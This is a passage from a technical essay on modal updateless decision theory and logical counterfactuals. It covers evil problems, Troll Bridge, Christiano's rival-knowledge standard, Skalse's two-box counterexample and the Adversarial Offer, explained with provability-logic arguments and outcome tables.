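| At least two, with different outcomes | "Ambiguous counterfactuals": PA proves no single outcome for the action |

For the agent that always picks the lowest action, the definition gives no answer about the other two. Fallenstein considers this reasonable because the universe is just a formula such as ⊤∧(⊥∨¬⊤), and nothing in it shows which symbols stand for the agent's action and would have to change.

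### A small optimality result

An agent and its universe are **fully informative** if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, the agent is optimal in the logical sense if no other action leads to a better outcome than the action it really takes. Modal UDT is optimal in this sense whenever it and its universe are fully informative:

1. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be an action that leads to it.
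2. Suppose the search stopped at an outcome better than j, with a proof about some action h. Since PA does not refute any action, h would lead to that better outcome, which contradicts the choice of j.
3. PA proves Aᵢ→Uⱼ, so the search stops at the pair (j, i) at the latest. By step 2 it stops while testing outcome j, and the agent takes an action that leads to j.

This leaves out some easy cases in which modal UDT does well. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, PA proves that the agent takes one box. PA therefore also proves that the agent does not take both boxes, so there are not enough counterfactuals about two-boxing.

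To include such cases, Fallenstein calls a pair **sufficiently informative** if it is fully informative or if GL proves Aᵢ→U₁ for some action i. The agent also counts as optimal if it gets outcome 1. The proof of the extended result needs one more step. If PA proves Aᵢ→U₁ for some i, the search stops while testing outcome 1, and because PA is sound, the agent actually gets outcome 1.

A refuted action never prevents this result from applying to modal UDT. If PA proves ¬Aᵢ, it also proves Aᵢ→U₁, so the pair is sufficiently informative. The result can fail to apply only when some action is ambiguous.

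Fallenstein called the result rather trivial, since the agent is judged by almost the same proofs that it uses. But the definitions can still serve as a warning that there is no reason to expect modal UDT to do well in a universe that is not sufficiently informative.

### Three failures and three verdicts

The following table applies the definition to UDT(PA) on three problems where it gets the second-best outcome and some other agent gets the best.

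| Problem | Action UDT(PA) takes | What the other action leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Evil problem for UDT(PA) | 1 | The second-best outcome |
| Action 1 wins if PA is consistent, otherwise action 2 | 2 | Ambiguous |
| Five-and-ten with the provability clause | 2 | The worst outcome |

By physical counterfactuals, all three are failures. By logical counterfactuals they differ.

On its evil problem, UDT(PA) gets the second-best outcome at every rank, whichever action it takes there. Both actions therefore lead to that outcome, and the agent is optimal. This agrees with intuition. The problem punishes whatever UDT(PA) does, so the agent could not have done better by acting differently, even though a different agent could. (If the victim is the agent that always takes action 1, there are not enough counterfactuals to say this.)

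On the second problem, UDT(PA) takes action 1 at rank 0, where it loses, and at rank 2, where it wins. The effect of action 1 is therefore ambiguous, and PA does not prove that either action leads to the best outcome. The pair does not meet the definition of "sufficiently informative", and this failure serves as a warning.

In the five-and-ten problem, UDT(PA) takes action 1 only at rank 0, where it gets 0, and takes action 2 at every other rank, where it gets 5. The pair is fully informative, so UDT(PA) counts as optimal, but this verdict is correct only if action 1 would really have yielded 0.

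There is good reason to think that action 1 would have paid 10. PA does not prove that UDT(PA) avoids action 1, because it would then also prove A₁→U₁, and the agent would take action 1. The condition for the penalty is therefore already false, and changing only the action gives 10. If what PA proves about the agent changed along with the action, PA would still have to be sound, so the payoff would again be 10. The payoff is 0 only if the agent takes action 1 and PA proves that it does not.

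The wrong verdict can arise even if the problem does not mention the agent inside a box. In Eisenstat's universe, which is provably extensional, UDT(PA) with the risky action first also takes that action only at rank 0 and gets 0 there. That universe is also fully informative, with the same misleading result.

Fallenstein offered the five-and-ten problem as a second counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths, because PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it yields 10. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* credits both counterexamples and proposes a revised conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

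### A defence of the agent's reasoning

*Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's universe as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the explosion −10, and not crossing 0. A Löbian argument like Fallenstein's shows that PA proves "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes", so the agent does not cross.

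The post accepts this decision, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe. It objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded.

One commenter found the reasoning sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and then the bridge would explode. A respondent compared this with chess, where a player considering a move should work out what follows on the board, without assuming that anyone who makes the move must be insane and will play badly afterward. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it. The commenter asked how such a mistake could arise in chess. The respondent conceded that such cases may be rare, but held that they still test whether a theory of counterfactuals is right.

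The agent is harder to defend in a probabilistic version, where it can weigh risks. It assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. If it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it stays off. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays off if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. This closely resembles Fallenstein's clause, which penalises taking an action that PA has ruled out.

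Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and it crosses anyway. Its expected utility from crossing is lower than from staying off, so it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. The agent can therefore prove that if the claim "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it can prove the claim itself. So the agent stays off the bridge, however confident it is that its logic is consistent. It would stay off even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses.

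*Troll Bridge* attributes the fault to treating an action as if it were an observation. It compares the agent to one that follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the action would indicate about the world. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory is usually taken to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The proof-based agent similarly avoids the bridge because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

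Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the ordinary five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen also argues that simple proof-searching agents must play chicken to be optimal, which counts against this remedy. *Troll Bridge* suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals may be needed instead, or that agents may remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

### Repeating the test in stronger systems

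A comment under *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a revised definition, since stronger systems already help modal UDT with evil problems. Under this definition, action i would lead to outcome j if, for some true closed formula φ, GL proves φ→(Aᵢ→Uⱼ) but does not prove φ→¬Aᵢ. A reply suggests that the formulas ¬□ⁿ⊥ are enough, which gives a notion of "i leads to j at level n". The test at level n ignores every rank below n.

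This restriction is necessary, because with arbitrary true formulas one action can lead to two outcomes. One example is the problem that rewards action 1 if PA+1 is consistent and action 2 if it is not. UDT(PA) takes action 2 only at ranks 1 and 2, and gets the best outcome at rank 1 and the second-best at rank 2. Action 2 therefore leads to the second-best outcome under a true formula that excludes only rank 1, but to the best outcome under one that excludes only rank 2. The formulas ¬□ⁿ⊥ cannot conflict in this way, because any rank allowed by the formula for a larger n is also allowed by the formulas for smaller n.

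The revised test gives a better verdict on the problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent. Rank 0 no longer counts at level 1, and the only remaining rank at which UDT(PA) takes action 1 is rank 2, where it wins. Action 1 therefore leads to the best outcome at level 1, so the test gives the correct result that UDT(PA) should have taken it.

On the five-and-ten problem, the revised test never gives the right answer of 10 at any level. At level 0, action 1 leads to a payoff of 0. From level 1 on, no rank remains at which UDT(PA) takes action 1, so there are not enough counterfactuals.

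The reply also sketches a new agent based on this test. It starts in PA, moves to PA+1 if the effect of some action is ambiguous, and so on up to a fixed level. The hope was that, under the revised definition, such agents would come close to optimality as the highest level increases. Unlike Taylor's escalating agent, this one repeats its whole search at each level.

Suppose the agent uses modal UDT's search order at the first level where no action is ambiguous. On the problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, it behaves like UDT(PA) up to rank 2. At rank 3 the effect of action 1 is ambiguous in PA, so the agent moves to PA+1, where action 1 leads to the best outcome. It takes action 1 from then on and wins. On the five-and-ten problem, PA gives a definite payoff for each action, so the agent stays in PA and gets 5.

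## What the agent is being compared with

UDT(PA) does worse than another agent on its evil problem, but it could not have done better by acting differently. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether UDT(PA) is compared with other agents or with its own alternative actions. Christiano, whose suggestion led to the improved optimality theorem, proposed a standard between these two, under which an agent should do as well as any other agent once it knows what that agent chooses.

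### A victim that knows its rival's choice

Christiano made the proposal in the comments under Fallenstein's post on evil problems. The evil-problem construction fails if agents randomise and the universe cannot observe their random choices, so he still found an optimal decision theory slightly plausible. Such a theory should do at least as well as any competitor on every extensional problem, provided it can take the competitor's choice into account. He expected updateless decision theory to be essentially the only theory with this property.

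Fallenstein replied with Problem 2 from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the ten-box problem, which also defeats agents that randomise. Christiano did not accept this as a counterexample, because the rival must work out what the victim does before choosing and so must think for longer. Agents with more time to think do better, and no one would expect an updateless agent with ten years of computing time to match a CDT agent with eleven. If the victim learned which box the rival takes, it could take the same one. Christiano concluded that the rival does better because it knows something the victim does not, not because it is wiser.

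He then asked whether this weaker standard has a counterexample, and whether one would need a prize that jumps with tiny changes in the losing agent's probabilities, as in Problem 2. A variant of Problem 1 is a counterexample without such a jump. In it, the probability that the second box holds $1 million equals the probability that an updateless agent takes only that box after hearing that a CDT agent takes both. The simulated agent hears the same news as the real one, so the news doesn't help, and the CDT agent still gets $1,000 more.

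This example does not contradict Christiano's theorem for modal agents, because the theorem's hypothesis covers both the rival's action and the rival's outcome. We can see why the outcome matters in a modal version of Problem 1, where the second box is full exactly if UDT(PA) takes only that box when it faces this same problem. As in the evil problem, the simulated action is given by a fixed point, and the problem is provably extensional. With one-boxing as action 1, UDT(PA) behaves as follows.

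| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes UDT(PA) takes | one | both | one |
| Payoff | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

UDT(PA) gets 1,000,000, and an agent that always takes both boxes gets 1,001,000. PA already proves that this rival takes both boxes, so adding the rival's choice as an axiom doesn't let UDT(PA) prove anything new. Adding the rival's payoff as well lets UDT(PA) prove that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, and it then takes both.

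In Christiano's variant, the simulated agent hears whatever the real one hears, so it would have this axiom too. It would then take both boxes, leaving the second box empty. The rival would get only 1,000, and the axiom would be false. No one could truthfully give this axiom to both agents, and the theorem covers only true axioms.

How much a rival's choice reveals also depends on the rival. On the evil problem for UDT(PA), the rival in Fallenstein's proof works out the victim's action and takes a different one. Its choice reveals the victim's action, a fact UDT(PA) lacks. A constant agent also wins this problem, but its choice reveals nothing.

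Christiano limited the standard to extensional problems. The last column of the table below gives the agent's payoff when its axioms include both the rival's choice and payoff.

| Problem | Rival | Rival's payoff | UDT(PA) | With the extra axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 aimed at UDT(PA) | always takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Five-and-ten with the provability clause, risky action first | always takes the risky action | 10 | 5 | 10 |
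| The same, safe action first | always takes the risky action | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Newcomb's problem with a proof-based predictor | always takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, PA already proves that the rival takes one box and finds it full, so the axiom adds nothing. Knowing how the rival fares does not help, because the predictor may be able to prove what the rival does but not what UDT(PA) does.

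In the five-and-ten problem with the safe action first, the agent knows that the rival gets 10 but cannot prove that it would get 10 itself, because GL cannot prove that the problem is extensional. So modal UDT meets Christiano's standard on provably extensional problems, but it can fail when a problem is extensional and GL cannot prove it.

### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, sets a similar trap without provability logic. Take any decision theory, XDT. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it, and nothing if XDT permits taking it. The agent knows all this and may take one box. There are three cases:

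- If XDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000. A rival that takes it ends up $1,000 ahead.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty. A rival that takes the transparent box again ends up $1,000 ahead.
- If XDT permits either box, the opaque box is empty. A rival that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any XDT agent, and better than one that takes the opaque box.

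In the last case, an XDT agent may take the transparent box and tie with the rival, but XDT does not guarantee this. Adding a rule that settles the choice produces a new theory with its own version of the problem. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities, the contents of the opaque box can depend on them too.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one action. Ratificationism, which permits only choices that still look best once the agent has settled on them, sometimes permits none, so Skalse does not count it as satisfactory. Skalse notes that a refinement called lexical ratificationism does meet the condition.

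The victim's choice makes a difference here, unlike in Fallenstein's evil problem, because a theory that recommended the opaque box would leave its followers with nothing. A version aimed at UDT(PA) can be worked out rank by rank. The agent takes the opaque box at one low rank, where it is empty, and then settles on the transparent box. It gets $1,000, although the opaque box actually holds $2,000.

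### Do the rivals face the same problem?

One could exclude the problem as unfair, but Skalse finds it hard to state a principle that would rule it out. The better choice is available to everyone, and the payoff depends only on the player's action. Whoever fills the boxes does not need to know who will play.

Newcomb's problem is more open to this sort of complaint because it requires an accurate prediction of the player, which some people doubt is possible. Skalse's problem requires only that someone can compute what XDT recommends, which must be possible if agents are to follow XDT at all. Defenders of causal decision theory can also say that one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem only because they find a full box, while two-boxers do as well as they can with an empty one. They can't say this about Skalse's problem, where every player finds the same boxes with the same contents.

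Another response is that XDT and its rival face different problems. An agent that knows it follows XDT can infer something about the opaque box from its own choice, because if it takes the box, XDT must permit this and the box must be empty. The rival cannot infer this from its own choice. To make the response precise, Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

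- **Physically equivalent:** the states, actions, consequences and utilities are the same.
- **Experientially equivalent:** the agents make the same observations before they decide.
- **Epistemically equivalent:** the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

We can test each requirement on two comparisons, assuming the agents know which theory they follow and can predict what it will make them do.

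| What a fair comparison requires | XDT against its rival | Evidential against causal agent in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equivalence | allowed | allowed |
| Experiential equivalence | allowed | allowed |
| Epistemic equivalence | excluded | excluded |

Only epistemic equivalence protects XDT, but it also undermines a standard argument about Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent predicts that it will take one box and infers that the opaque box is full. A causal agent predicts that it will take both and infers that the opaque box is empty. Because their beliefs differ, on this view they face different problems, and the evidential agent's larger payoff is not evidence for evidential decision theory. The comparison is valid only if the agents cannot predict their own actions. Skalse grants that some people may find this undesirable.

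The verdicts are the same for Fallenstein's evil problem. All agents face the same table of outcomes, and modal agents make no observations. But PA proves that the victim gets the second-best outcome and that the rival in Fallenstein's proof gets the best, so the two agents are not epistemically equivalent.

Taken literally, epistemic equivalence excludes far more than evil problems. On the plain problem that rewards action 2, PA proves that an agent that always takes action 1 gets the second-best outcome and that one that always takes action 2 gets the best. If these agents know what PA proves about them, they have different beliefs and so can't be compared, even though one has clearly chosen better. A usable version would have to ignore an agent's beliefs about its own action but still count the beliefs that distinguish XDT from its rival.

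One can also accept the comparison and argue that XDT still chooses correctly. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it recommended the opaque box, they would get nothing. This argument relies on logical counterfactuals, and Fallenstein's definition supports it because, under that definition, taking the opaque box leads to a payoff of 0 for UDT(PA).

Skalse compares this response to saying that a winning lottery ticket may still have been irrational to buy. The analogy is imperfect because a lottery player lacks information, while an XDT agent's information logically determines what the box contains. It would also be odd to call the rival's choice wrong when it collects $2,000, so the rational action would have to depend on which theory an agent follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

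### Avoidable losses

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, conclude that earning the maximum in every circumstance is "not a realistic desideratum for a decision theory". They cite Skalse, but their own example is a problem that rewards agents simply for using a rival theory. Their example is weaker than Skalse's argument because anyone can dismiss such a problem as unfair.

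They judge causal decision theory by a lower standard. An agent should not lose money when it could walk away and lose nothing. In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, a seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box that the buyer takes contains money with probability 0.25. The buyer's expected result is

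0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A causal agent buys a box anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Since the agent cannot causally affect the contents, it values that box at $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it.

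Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this to a sure loss. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal agent expects that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. They consider such cases more serious than Newcomb's problem because people may never meet Newcomb's predictor, but a seller who can profit from causal agents has an incentive to set up the Adversarial Offer.

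Modal UDT passes this test if the seller predicts by running the agent. Buying a box then always loses $1, and declining costs nothing. The agent first checks each of its three actions, at some low rank, for a way to gain $2 and finds none. It then proves that declining costs nothing, and declines.

The same reasoning applies to any problem, fair or not. If modal UDT's proof system proves that some action leads to a particular outcome, the agent's search stops at that outcome or a better one. Because the system is sound, the agent gets the outcome at which its search stops. It therefore never does worse than an alternative whose exact outcome it can prove.

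In Newcomb's problem with a proof-based predictor, PA can prove that taking both boxes yields either 1,000 or 1,001,000. But PA does not prove which of the two UDT(PA) would get, and the agent only searches for proofs of an exact outcome. It takes one box and gets nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed at least 1,000. This is a much worse failure than losing an evil problem, where the agent could not have gained anything by acting differently.

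### Scoring theories over many problems

The forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends functional decision theory (FDT), which belongs to the same family as timeless and updateless decision theory. It proposes giving every problem a weight and adding up each theory's weighted payoffs. Problems designed to favour one theory then tend to cancel out. For example, suppose one predictor pays $1 million to anyone who uses causal decision theory (CDT), and another pays the same to anyone who uses FDT. If the two problems have equal weight, neither theory gains an advantage from the pair.

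The post also excludes problems that deceive a simulated agent. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor fills the box if the player would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so CDT earns $1 million more than FDT. "Newcomb's Apology" reverses the rule, so FDT earns that much more. The post argues that this leaves fair problems in which agents know their situation, and that FDT does better on these.

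Evil problems are harder to cancel. They involve no deception and require no information about the player's theory. Some do come in pairs, as in the earlier small example, where each theory beat the other on one of the two evil problems. But the evil problems for UDT(PA) and UDT(PA+1) do not balance, since UDT(PA+1) wins one of them and UDT(PA) wins neither. With positive weights on these problems alone, UDT(PA+1), the stronger version, always scores higher. Other fair problems favour the weaker version, so the total depends on the weights, which symmetry does not determine.

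One commenter argued that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because it penalises agents for taking the action that is causally most useful. They also noted that each theory defines expected utility in its own way, so each is best by its own definition. On this view, CDT is a theory of which action is rational in a particular situation, while FDT and updateless decision theory are theories of which algorithm is best across all situations. Another person replied that nearly everyone agrees about which outcomes are better, and that a theory should be judged by the outcomes it obtains. That standard does not settle which theory is best on evil problems, where a theory can win one problem only by losing another.

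### What the modal setting leaves out

Modal UDT needs a halting oracle to run, but because GL is decidable, anyone who has the formulas can compute a modal agent's actions without an oracle. Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that does this for pairs of modal agents, fast enough to check the examples in the paper on program cooperation. The implementation of modal UDT followed in February 2015, according to the links under *A primer on provability logic*.

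The agent also ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. Soares and Fallenstein describe their agents' preferences by a utility function, but a search from the best outcome to the worst uses only the order of the outcomes. In Eisenstat's universe with the risky action first, UDT(PA) takes the safe action, worth 5, whether the risky action is worth 10 or 10 million. It has no probabilities either, so it cannot accept a small risk that PA is inconsistent in exchange for a large gain.

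In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of updateless decision theory that maximise expected utility, and ask when agents keep their properties over time, which they call "tiling". Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle in earlier work, which used agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Stuart Armstrong had noted that agents who reason probabilistically avoid that obstacle, and Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for them. Tiling is a different goal from optimality, and the probabilistic agent at the troll's bridge still goes wrong through a Löbian argument.

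Modal UDT receives an exact description of its universe, as formulas for the outcomes, so it never has to learn how the world works. It also makes no observations, so the setting does not test whether it can choose a policy without updating on them, the feature that gives updateless decision theory its name. LaVictoire objected that the name "modal UDT" overstates what the agent does, but saw that the name was becoming entrenched.

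The proof system must also be sound. The agent cannot establish this itself, so its designer has to decide whether to use a stronger system.

Fallenstein defended such simplified models because they let us prove exactly what an agent does. Writing everything out also exposes hidden assumptions, such as the need for a problem to be fair.

A theorem about agents with limited resources would remove one of the larger idealisations. It would also fit Christiano's comparison of agents with ten and eleven years to think, since a limit on proof length is a rough stand-in for computing time. Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein proved such a theorem during Easwaran's visit in 2014. Fallenstein called it more complicated than the modal version and promised a separate post, but described it as unpublished when presenting the evil problems. Neither of Fallenstein's posts on the modal theorems gives its statement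 or proof. The posts that link to *A primer on provability logic* include those on both modal results and the implementation, but not the promised post. This is only weak evidence that the post never appeared, since a post about bounded proofs would not have needed to cite an introduction to modal logic.
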